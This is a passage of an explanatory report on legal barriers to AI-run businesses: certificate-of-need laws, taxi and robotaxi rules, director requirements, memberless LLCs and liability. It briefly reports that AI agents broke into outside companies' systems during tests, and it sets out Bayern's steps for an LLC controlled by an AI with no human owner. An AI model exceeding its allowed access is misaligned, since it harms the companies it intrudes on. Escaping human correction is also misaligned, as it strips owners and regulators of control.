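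Several of the remaining states are loosening their rules. Rhode Island's 2026 budget raised the threshold for reviewing new buildings to $50 million and exempted home health agencies and drug treatment centres. HFMA's *Fast Finance* (2026) reports that Tennessee will end the requirement for most acute care hospitals in 2030. Some of the pressure comes from the federal government, which once used health money to spread certificate-of-need laws. CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* (2026) describes a $50 billion rural health fund whose administrators give higher scores to states that weaken these laws. It reports that six states indicated such plans in their applications, while HFMA puts the number at nearly half of the 35.

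### Effects on supply, cost and quality

Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, reviewed 90 articles and other sources and found little agreement among them. Three studies found that the laws reduced mortality, three that they increased it and five that they made no difference. Nine found that the laws improved access to care, sixteen that they worsened it and two that they had no effect on it. The better studies of hospital spending suggested that the laws had little or no overall effect.

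The review then converted these findings into money, including a value for each year of life gained or lost. It put the laws' benefits in 2008 at $3.6 billion and their costs at $3.9 billion, 8% higher. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty, with a 90% range from a net benefit of $3.6 billion to a net cost of $6 billion. Conover and Bailey estimated a 54% chance that benefits exceed costs, but the average result is a loss because the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. Most of the evidence on deaths came from heart surgery, and the search for studies ended in 2010.

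Newer studies also give mixed results, partly because they look at different services. *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (Stratmann and Koopman, 2016) compared states over almost three decades and found about 30% fewer hospitals per person in those with certificate-of-need laws. Other differences between the states may explain part of the gap. *Certificate-of-need laws and substance use treatment* (Bailey, Lu and Vogt, 2022) used surveys of treatment centres from 2002 to 2019 and found no significant effect on the number of centres, beds or clients, but centres in states with the laws were 6% less likely to accept private insurance.

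*Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad, 2010) studied heart surgery in Pennsylvania after the state dropped its certificate-of-need law in 1996. New surgical programmes opened and more patients went to the better surgeons, but the cost of setting up the programmes roughly cancelled out the gains.

Drawing on almost 130 studies, the libertarian Cato Institute judged certificate of need laws more harshly (Pifer Parduhn 2026, *New Cato report excoriates certificate of need laws*). Cato opposes this kind of regulation in general, but the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department also concluded in 2004 that the laws generally failed to contain costs and could protect established hospitals from competition.

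Defenders of the laws argue that two half-empty heart units in one town cost more than one busy unit, and that surgeons who operate more often tend to get better results. They add that a newcomer could take the profitable patients and leave the rest. Suppose a hospital breaks even by earning $1,000 on each of 80 insured patients and losing $4,000 on each of 20 patients who cannot pay. If a new surgery centre attracts 20 of the insured patients, the hospital loses $20,000 and may have to cut charity care.

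An AI-run centre with very low costs could attract those patients faster than a conventional one, so this objection would apply especially strongly to it. But a state can protect charity care without limiting the number of hospitals. Tennessee's new law will replace the certificate with a licence that requires hospitals to treat patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and to provide a comparable amount of charity care. An AI-run hospital could compete under that rule if it accepted the same duties.

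### What the rule would do to an AI-run clinic

How much a certificate-of-need law affects an AI-run clinic depends mainly on what the clinic plans to build. An ordinary doctor's office usually needs no certificate. NCSL's *Certificate of Need State Laws* describes Alabama's law as covering hospitals, nursing facilities, rehabilitation centres and outpatient clinics associated with a hospital. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, works online, so it would have no building to submit for approval even in a state with a strict law.

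An AI-run hospital would face the full procedure. If the state found no need for more beds, the company could not open at any price, so the compliance cost t in the survival condition would be infinite in that area. The company could still look for a different legal category. *The certificate-of-need updates that shaped 2025*, from Becker's ASC Review, describes a case in which a state lawyer argued that a surgeon in North Carolina needs a certificate to open an operating room but not a "procedure room". An AI company could also treat or monitor patients at home. The existing hospital's certificate would still keep rival hospitals out, but it would not guarantee patients.

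Certificate-of-need rules don't stop a hospital that already has its certificate from replacing its managers with AI, because the agency approved the number of beds, not how the hospital is run. In the earlier example, a human-run organization has costs of 100 per unit and an AI-run one has costs of 60. In a competitive market, a hospital that automated would have to pass much of that saving on to patients and insurers. If its certificate keeps rivals out, it could continue to charge 100 and keep the extra 40 per unit.

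The certificate lets the hospital's owners decide whether to keep human managers. In an open market, they might have to automate or close. When the certificate limits competition, a charity or local government that prefers human managers can keep them and still cover its costs, but an owner who mainly wants profit still has a strong reason to automate.

Some states also review who buys a hospital. Connecticut's new law will require review when a buyer acquires at least 25% of a facility's assets or shares, or when control of its board changes, according to National Law Review's *Everything Old is New Again* (2026). That could stop an AI company from entering the market by buying an existing hospital. The law would apparently not cover a hospital whose owners and board stayed the same while AI took over its staffing, purchasing and budgets.

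### Taxi medallions and Uber

In 1937, New York City limited the number of taxis by requiring each one to carry a medallion, a metal plate that served as its permit. For decades the city had fewer than 14,000 medallions. Owners could drive the taxi themselves, lease the medallion to another driver or sell it. Because the medallion came without a car, its price measured how much buyers expected to earn from the limit on competition.

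New York taxi medallions sold for more than $1 million before Uber and Lyft arrived, but their price later fell below $200,000, according to Clubic's *New York va-t-elle autoriser les robotaxis Waymo dans ses rues ?*. Competition was only part of the cause. A 2019 *New York Times* investigation found that reckless lending had pushed up the earlier price. Many drivers had borrowed heavily to buy a medallion and could not repay their loans.

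The city still had a cap, but it covered only taxis that passengers could hail on the street. Cars that customers booked in advance needed a different licence, and the city did not limit how many of those it issued. Before smartphones, booking a car took a phone call and some waiting. Uber's app reduced that to a few seconds, so a booked car became nearly as convenient as a taxi.

In many other cities Uber let people use their own cars without any taxi licence, and argued that it was a technology company that only connected drivers with passengers. Regulators responded in different ways:

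- California created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies in 2013. It required insurance and background checks but set no limit on the number of cars, and many other states passed similar laws.
- The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service, so member states could require it to follow their transport rules.
- New York City froze most new ride-hailing licences in 2018 and set minimum pay for drivers. By then the city had several times as many ride-hailing cars as yellow taxis.

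Taxi medallions protected their owners for more than 70 years, then lost most of their value within a few years, although the medallion system was never repealed. A certificate of need could be harder to avoid, since services such as heart surgery cannot be provided through an app. But the history of taxis suggests that a permit stops protecting its holders if a new service outside its legal category meets the same need and becomes popular before regulators act.

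Uber kept human drivers but automated much of the management. Its software assigns trips and sets fares, which dispatchers and city regulators used to do. The medallion cap limited the number of taxis but did not itself protect drivers. An owner could have used a medallion for a self-driving car if another law had not required a human at the wheel.

### Where driverless taxis may operate

*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo, a self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities by June 2026. By October it was operating in 15. The rules for self-driving cars vary greatly from place to place. The entries for California, Arkansas, Colorado and Washington, D.C., rely mainly on *Highly automated vehicles*, a guide to state laws from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

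| Place | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| California | Companies may operate without a driver if they have state permits |
| Arkansas | Companies may operate, but with a licensed driver in the car for the first six months |
| Colorado | Companies may operate cars that do all the driving themselves |
| Washington, D.C. | The law allows testing only |
| New York | State law requires a human driver with a hand on the wheel |
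| Illinois | A bill for a pilot programme has not left committee, and people drive Waymo's cars |
| Minneapolis | The council tried to require a human in the driver's seat, but the mayor vetoed the rule |

Permission can also be partial. California barred Waymo from its highways in November 2026, and the company then took its cars off highways nationwide, according to *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026). California cities have little power of their own. The state approved Waymo's service in San Diego over the local transit agency's objections, and the city council could only ask for more safeguards, according to *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026).

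### Who asked for a human driver

In New York, the opposition came mainly from drivers and their unions. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents about 28,000 drivers, and the Transport Workers Union lobbied against the plan, Clubic reports. Hochul withdrew it a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. Waymo's permits to test in New York City with a human behind the wheel expired on 31 March. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who had once joined taxi drivers in a hunger strike, said the city would stand by its workers.

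In Illinois, the Service Employees International Union estimates that each driverless car replaces about four jobs (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). The Teamsters union is fighting a bill to allow driverless taxis in Washington, D.C. It claims that similar bills failed in 2026 in every state that considered one, including Oregon, Maryland and Virginia (Teamsters Local 639, 2026, *DC Teamsters, Labor Coalition Demand City Council Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill*).

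Minneapolis came closest to adopting a new rule meant expressly to protect drivers. In October 2026 its council voted 7–6 to require a "human monitor" with a driving licence in the driver's seat of every driverless taxi. Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, said it would protect nearly 10,000 ride-hailing drivers, Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors* reports. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day, calling it a "back door ban", according to CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that the council needed nine votes to override the veto and got seven.

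The drivers had similar allies in New York and Minneapolis, but the existing state laws differed. New York already required a human at the wheel, so Waymo needed the legislature to change the law, and the drivers won when it did nothing. Minnesota's legislature had passed no rules for driverless taxis, so the drivers needed a new law, and they lost when a single official blocked it. An old rule that happens to require a human may therefore protect people better than a campaign for a new one, at least while politicians disagree.

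Waymo called the Minneapolis proposal "a de facto ban", and a simple calculation supports that claim. Suppose a human-driven taxi costs $20 an hour for the driver and $10 for the car, while a driverless one costs $15 an hour in all. Paying the required monitor $16 an hour would raise the driverless taxi's cost to $31, just above the human-driven taxi's $30. The protection would end if the driverless car's own cost fell below $14. The rule would still save some jobs, because every car would need a monitor, but those workers would earn less than drivers, have little to do and have no say in how Waymo runs its business.

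In FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), Frey compared drivers to elevator operators, whose jobs disappeared. He also argued that driverless cars would help disabled passengers. Some of these passengers had told the council that drivers cancelled their rides because they had a wheelchair or service animal. Years earlier, Frey had written the ordinance that legalized ride-hailing in the city.

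Supporters of the monitor rule also cited safety, but the available evidence does not favour human drivers overall. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human-driven ones, though on a limited scale. But Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* lists cases in which the cars blocked an ambulance and drove into oncoming traffic. A regulator could respond by restricting where the cars go, as California did with highways, or how they behave near emergencies. Putting a monitor in every car would cost much more, and it makes most sense as a way to protect jobs.

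Congress could remove many of these local barriers at once. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, would forbid states to "prohibit in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of automated driving systems, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). It has not become law. In May, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a $580 billion transport funding bill that includes national rules for self-driving trucks and buses. Most of the bill concerns roads, bridges, public transport and rail, so the vote is weak evidence of support for those rules. The rules would still require a human on board any self-driving truck or bus that carries hazardous materials or mainly children, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

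## Company law and fiduciary duty: who may direct an organization

Under certificate-of-need rules, a hospital's owners can still replace their managers with AI. Company law affects that choice more directly because it limits who can direct a company and sets duties for those who do. Since nearly every large business is a company, a strict requirement of human direction would cover more businesses than any occupational licence. But the existing requirement is easy to meet, and some kinds of company can avoid it altogether.

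### Who can be a director

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies. Its *General Corporation Law* places each corporation's business under the direction of a board and requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. One director is enough unless the corporation's own rules require more, and that person may also hold every other office, so a Delaware corporation can operate with a single human in its management.

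Until 2006 a British company's directors could all be other companies, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2017). The *Companies Act 2006* now requires at least one human director. Other companies may fill the remaining seats, according to the Act's official note. An AI system cannot take one of those seats because it is not a legal person, but an AI-managed company could. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that would reserve every seat for humans, with some exceptions, but the government has brought it into force only for limited purposes.

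If a British company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months. A company that ignores the order commits an offence, and in England and Wales it can be fined up to £500 a day for a continuing breach. Paying someone to serve as director would usually cost less than these fines.

India's rules are stricter. *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* (Jain, 2026) explains that a board may consist "only of individuals", that at least one must spend 182 days in India, and that each needs an identification number linked to the national identity system. South Africa also bars companies from serving as directors. Bizcommunity's *King V and the Companies Act* cites a University of Fort Hare article arguing that South African directors may delegate their duties only to a natural or juristic person, which AI is not.

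### AI systems in the boardroom

Some companies have announced AI board members anyway. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment fund, said it had given a board seat to VITAL, a program that analysed possible investments. In 2024 Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting board observer.

Neither system legally became a director. An observer attends meetings and may comment, but owes no fiduciary duties and cannot bind the company. VITAL could not be a director because Hong Kong law, like British law, allows only legal persons to be directors. The announcements attracted publicity, so they are weak evidence of how much either system influenced decisions.

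VITAL may still have had more power than its legal status suggests. Jain reports that the managing partner said the fund would not invest without VITAL's approval. If the fund kept to that policy, VITAL could veto any investment, and the human directors only had to agree to respect its decisions. A rule about who may hold a board seat does little to prevent such an arrangement.

### What directors must do

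Directors' duties could be a bigger obstacle to AI-run companies than the rule on who may serve as a director. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, who had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. A board that approved an AI system's merger proposal in the same way would have no better defence.

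Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on advice from officers, employees and carefully chosen outside experts. The law describes these advisers as persons, so it is unclear whether directors are also protected when they rely directly on an AI system's advice. They probably would be if an officer examined the AI's analysis and presented it to the board. Elani Vogel, a South African forensics manager quoted by Bizcommunity, similarly recommends that a human expert who understands the model validate its output, and that the directors then reach their own decision. An AI-run company would have to pay a human expert to do this.

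The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Jain argues that an AI system cannot owe such a duty because it has no interests to set aside, and that any bias in its output comes from whoever built or trained it. That bias could still harm the company. For example, an AI manager whose developer also sold cloud computing might favour that developer's services. The human directors would have to watch for such bias.

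Delaware courts also expect directors to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, and to respond to its warnings. After a listeria outbreak killed three people, a shareholder sued directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The state's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed in 2019. If an AI manager lost track of a food factory's hygiene rules, as Luna did with its shop's attendance policy, the directors could face a lawsuit unless they had arranged an independent check.

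These duties leave plenty of room for AI management. Delaware requires only that the business be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, so directors can delegate daily decisions but not the power of direction itself. In 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster, a judge on Delaware's business court, ruled against an agreement that required the board of Moelis, an investment bank, to get its founder's consent for many important decisions. He held that the statute prevails over market practice. A court might also have struck down a contract that bound a board to obey an AI system. But within months the legislature amended the statute to allow agreements like the one at Moelis.

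Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a decision was proper, and do not ask whether it was wise, if the directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts. The rule can protect a board whether it chooses or rejects AI managers, but not directors who never considered the matter. Many Delaware corporations also have a clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a director who knowingly ignored everything an AI manager did could still have to pay damages.

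### One compliant director

Suppose the law requires a human director, and an AI-run firm pays someone $30,000 a year to be its only director and sign whatever the AI recommends. The human-run competitor would have had a director anyway, so the rule adds nothing to its costs. In the earlier example, the human-run firm's unit cost was $100 and the AI-run firm's was $60. If the AI-run firm sells 10,000 units a year, the director adds $3 per unit and raises its cost to $63. The rule would protect the human-run firm only from rivals that sell fewer than 750 units a year. If a rival's founder served as director without pay, the rule would not protect the human-run firm even at that scale.

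Such a director violates the spirit of the law, and probably the law itself. Bizcommunity reports that in a 1980 South African case, *Fisheries Development Corporation v Jorgensen*, the judge held that a careful director may rely on information from others but must still consider it and exercise independent judgment. English courts have also punished directors who served in name only. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, were listed as directors of thousands of companies they knew little about, and a court later disqualified one man who had been a director of more than a thousand.

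However, someone has to bring the case. Directors usually owe their duties to the company, and its shareholders normally enforce them. If a single owner wants AI to run the business and appoints a director who agrees, neither has any reason to sue. Andon Labs owns Luna's shop outright, so no outside shareholder can complain that the AI has too much freedom. Creditors may gain a remedy if the company becomes insolvent, and regulators can act against some abuses, but a solvent company with one satisfied owner faces little risk. Human competitors cannot sue over a director's breach of duty because the director does not owe that duty to them.

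Companies with outside investors face more scrutiny. American stock exchanges generally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an audit committee of at least three members, and a shareholder who loses money can sue the board. Fiduciary duty may therefore be a greater obstacle for a listed company that wants to replace its managers with AI than for a private startup that never had human managers. Many incumbents are listed, so the law could hinder their move to AI while doing little to protect them from a private AI-run rival.

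The law journal post *Algorithms as Legal Entities* asks whether humans who act solely at an algorithm's direction consent to the contracts they sign, or whether the algorithm is acting as the company's agent. This question should seldom stop an AI-run firm from trading, because American law already treats a program as a tool of the person or company that uses it. An order placed by the firm's software would bind the firm, much as a ticket sold on an airline's website binds the airline.

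### A company with no people in it

Delaware requires corporations to have human directors, but the rule does not apply to limited liability companies (LLCs), which have a simpler structure. An LLC's owners, called members, can manage it themselves or appoint managers, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets most of the rules. Delaware lets that agreement remove fiduciary duties, though the parties must still deal with each other in good faith under the contract. One person could own an LLC that has no board and let software make its decisions.

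That owner could still overrule the software or rewrite the agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that American law allows a company to go further and have no owner. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as an AI system decides.
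3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any rights over its software to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The company could still own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer, so the AI could in effect do these things through it without legislators having to recognize the AI as a legal person.

The last step, keeping the LLC in existence without members, is controversial. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, noticed that the law does not list this provision among the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. If the founder can replace the 90 days with an unlimited period, the company can continue indefinitely. Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight, but an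 official comment added to the model law in 2013 confirms that the parties can change the rule.

Matt Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, doubts that courts would accept an LLC with no members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so he argues that it stops being an LLC when the last member leaves. He also thinks courts would reject a company without humans as contrary to the purpose of LLC laws. Bayern replies that a definition does not override the detailed rules on dissolution, and that New York's rules allow periods without members. Virginia lets founders create an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave.

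Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but his examples do not show that a court would let a business run forever with nobody in charge. Lawyers use memberless LLCs mainly as empty companies that do not have an owner yet, or to cover a gap after a member dies. A judge could accept those temporary uses and still refuse to allow a permanent one. No court appears to have decided the question.

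Bayern also offers ways around it. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other and then leave both, so that each has a member but no human controls either. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) calls Bayern's reading of the rules on memberless companies questionable but accepts that this arrangement would work. Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. In Bayern's example, an LLC has 1,000 members scattered around the world, and any change needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 members to promise always to vote no, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour. In a blog post, Bayern (2019) asks whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

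A court might find out about one of these companies only after it had traded for years. Bayern imagines an AI-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that an AI controls the LLC. They might dislike the arrangement, but it is hard to say what legal wrong they have suffered or whether the seller should get the house back. Even a court order to dissolve the LLC would only begin the process of selling its assets and paying its debts, which can take years.

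This answers complaints from neighbours well but is weaker against action by the state, which could seek to dissolve the company without claiming any loss. Banks may be a more immediate obstacle, because American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it. Bayern's first essay avoided this problem by having the software use Bitcoin, but many landlords, suppliers and tax offices want ordinary money.

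LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepted much of Bayern's legal argument and found the consequences alarming. He argued that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that governments could not tell which companies had algorithms in control because they did not know who controlled the companies they registered. He expected algorithm-controlled companies to prosper first in crime, since a court cannot imprison an algorithm. He also thought Congress was unlikely to require companies to name the people who control them. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025, so the problem of detecting algorithmic control remains.

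Gervais and Nay brought a more optimistic version of the argument to *Science* in 2023. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* summarizes their claim as being that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company already. They want developers to build legal rules into AI systems, and argue that an AI responsible for keeping an LLC insured would have an incentive to obey the law. Nay has a commercial interest in the idea, because he runs Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and is helping to design Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies. (Argentina also has a proposal to change its rules.)

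### Why most owners would stay

Most businesses do not need a memberless company. A founder who withdraws gives up the profits and the power to correct the AI, and saves only the small cost of having an owner or director. The company would also struggle to raise money, because selling shares in itself would give it owners again. Investors who want AI management can get it from an ordinary corporation with one human director.

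Some people might still want an organization controlled by an algorithm. LoPucki suggests that a donor might trust an algorithm more than a charity's trustees to follow instructions after the donor's death. A criminal might want a company that earns money with no visible owner. Bayern expects some programmers to build one for the challenge, and some customers to fund a service that does not need to make a profit. Human-run firms might struggle to compete with such a service because it could charge only what it costs to run, but without investors it might grow slowly.

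The cost of the technology is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2018 LoPucki estimated that a computer able to run a suitable AI system might cost between $500,000 and $1 million. The AI that runs Luna's shop has cost a small fraction of that. But the shop has lost money, and a company with no owner would have nobody to cover such losses.

Some advocates of AI-run companies still want humans to own them. Arbel (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company run by AI systems but owned by humans, so that the AI's actions can be traced to a human owner. The company would own the computing power and other resources its AI managers need, which should discourage them from sharing control with AI systems that have different goals. Arbel predicts, on theoretical grounds, that these companies would develop stable goals and respond rationally to the threat of liability. The A-corp would change only who manages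 a company, while Bayern's construction also removes its owners.

### Could the duty of care require AI?

The duty of care could eventually work against human-run firms. If AI systems consistently made better decisions than managers, shareholders might argue that a careful board would have used them. There is a precedent in negligence law. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs did not carry radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

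Company directors have much more protection than tug owners. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware board that studied AI management and chose to keep its human managers would almost certainly win in court, even if the choice cost the company money. South African directors must show the care and skill reasonably expected of someone in their position, so the standard there could rise as more boards use AI. But courts rarely punish directors for an honest business decision just because it turned out badly. Luna is also far less reliable than a court would want before requiring AI management.

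A duty to consult AI is more plausible. Delaware directors must consider the important information reasonably available to them, and a cheap, reliable AI analysis of a merger could come to count as such information. Directors would remain free to reject the advice. But if the AI warned against a $50 million acquisition and the board went ahead and lost the money, the shareholders' lawyers could show the court the written warning. Cautious boards might start approving whatever the AI recommends to avoid creating such evidence against themselves. The directors of a human-run firm could then end up merely signing off on the AI's decisions, without ever having decided to hand it control.

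Shareholders can also act without a court. In most Delaware corporations, a majority of the votes can remove directors at any time and for any reason, so investors who think AI would halve the company's costs can elect a board that agrees. Owners who want to keep human managers can defend against this by keeping most of the votes with a family or foundation, or by making the company a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a social purpose against profit. Neither defence lowers the company's costs, so the company would still have to survive competition from AI-run firms.

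## Liability and insurance: who pays for harm

Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so a customer harmed by an AI-run company will usually sue the company itself. Liability law lets such a company operate but makes it pay for some of the harm it causes. Liability could protect human-run firms if AI-run rivals had to pay more for similar mistakes or could not insure against them. But it can also favour an AI-run firm, especially one with little money to lose.

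### Four kinds of liability

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. A defendant who omits the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose a $20 blood test would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that a drug causes a $100,000 injury. The test would prevent $100 in expected harm, so a clinic that skips it is negligent, but would not be if the test cost $150. Few courts do this calculation so openly. In malpractice cases, juries usually ask what competent members of the profession would have done.

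An employer has to pay when an employee's negligence at work injures someone, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. Courts apply this rule to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting, and in many countries to companies that make or sell defective products. A person injured by a product must still prove that it was defective. American courts often ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which brings product liability close to negligence.

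These rules apply differently to a physician's mistake and to the same mistake by an AI system:

| Rule | A physician at a human-run clinic errs | The AI at an AI-run clinic errs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The patient must show that a competent physician would have acted differently | The patient must show that the company chose, tested or monitored the AI carelessly |
| Vicarious liability | The clinic pays for its employee's negligence | It is unclear whether the rule applies, because the AI is not an employee |
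| Product liability | It seldom applies, because medical care is a service | The AI's developer may have to pay for a defect, and so may a clinic that sells the AI under its own name |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | It does not apply | It does not apply at present |

Vicarious liability leaves a gap that could help AI-run firms. If an employed physician overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, the clinic pays even if it is well managed. If an AI system made the same mistake, an AI-run clinic could argue that it was not careless because it had bought a well-tested system and monitored it properly. A court could close the gap by treating the AI like an employee and comparing its decision with a competent physician's.

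### Blaming the AI

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

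The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also easy, because the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the same website. A patient misdiagnosed by an AI system would find it harder to prove that the company was careless.

California has barred the airline's argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature's analysis of the bill gave the example of a company that tries to escape liability for an AI's misdiagnosis by arguing that the system acted independently.

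The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the injury, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else. The injured person must still prove negligence or a defect. The statute therefore removes a defense that only AI users would have had, but it does not make an AI-run clinic liable where a human-run clinic would not be.

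### Why a safer AI could still pay more

Product liability could put AI-run firms at a disadvantage even when they injure fewer people. Suppose a human-run clinic and an AI-run clinic each treat 10,000 patients a year. The physicians injure ten patients, four of them through negligence, and the AI injures five. Each injury costs $100,000. The human-run clinic pays only for the four negligent injuries, or $40 per patient. If courts attribute every injury the AI causes to a product defect, the AI-run clinic or its supplier pays for all five, or $50 per patient.

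The $10 difference per patient acts as a compliance cost on the AI-run clinic. It disappears if the AI improves enough to injure only four patients, and at three injuries the AI-run clinic has the lower cost. Unlike a licence or permit requirement, liability is a barrier that an AI system can overcome by becoming safer.

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott objected to this difference in treatment. He argued that strict liability discourages companies from automating work even where automation would prevent injuries. He proposed that once a maker can show that its system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the system under negligence too.

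It is unclear whether American courts will treat AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed only where they concerned the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

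Two 2025 Senate bills would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional such as a physician or lawyer uses their system, provided the developers publish information about how it works. The professional would remain responsible to the client.

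The RISE Act would give human-run practices some advantage. A developer could sell its system to a physician with limited legal risk, but would lose that protection if it used the system to replace the physician. However, the physician would be liable for the AI's mistakes.

### Europe's directives

The European Union has chosen strict liability for AI products. According to Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*, the EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that sells another firm's AI system under its own brand can be liable. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a manufacturer may also be liable for defects that arise from later updates, or from what an AI system learns while the manufacturer still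 controls it.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, and the company must then disprove this. A company can still defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

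These rules could raise costs for an AI-run clinic, but they would affect an AI-run accounting firm much less. The directive covers injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. If an AI adviser loses a client's savings or misses a tax deadline, the client must rely on contract or negligence law, just as with a human adviser. A company that uses AI to provide a service may also argue that it never sold its customer a product. If that argument succeeds, the developer could have to pay instead.

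By early November 2026 only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law, Eversheds Sutherland reports, while 12 other member states had started and 13 had reported no significant progress. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so people in countries that finish late may have to rely on older rules for a while. Great Britain still follows rules based on the EU's 1985 directive, though the Law Commission is reviewing them.

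In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did, so claimants would not have had to explain how the system worked internally. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Claims outside product liability therefore still depend on national law. Micallef Grimaud (2026) writes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that proving a malfunction and who is responsible for it under national law takes complex case-by-case analysis.

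In October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament revived the idea of a new liability law. The centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive may not cover these stages, because it applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service.

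### Companies that cannot pay

If a court orders a company to pay $10 million but the company owns only $1 million, the injured people will receive no more than $1 million. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a mathematical model to show that such a company has too little reason to be careful.

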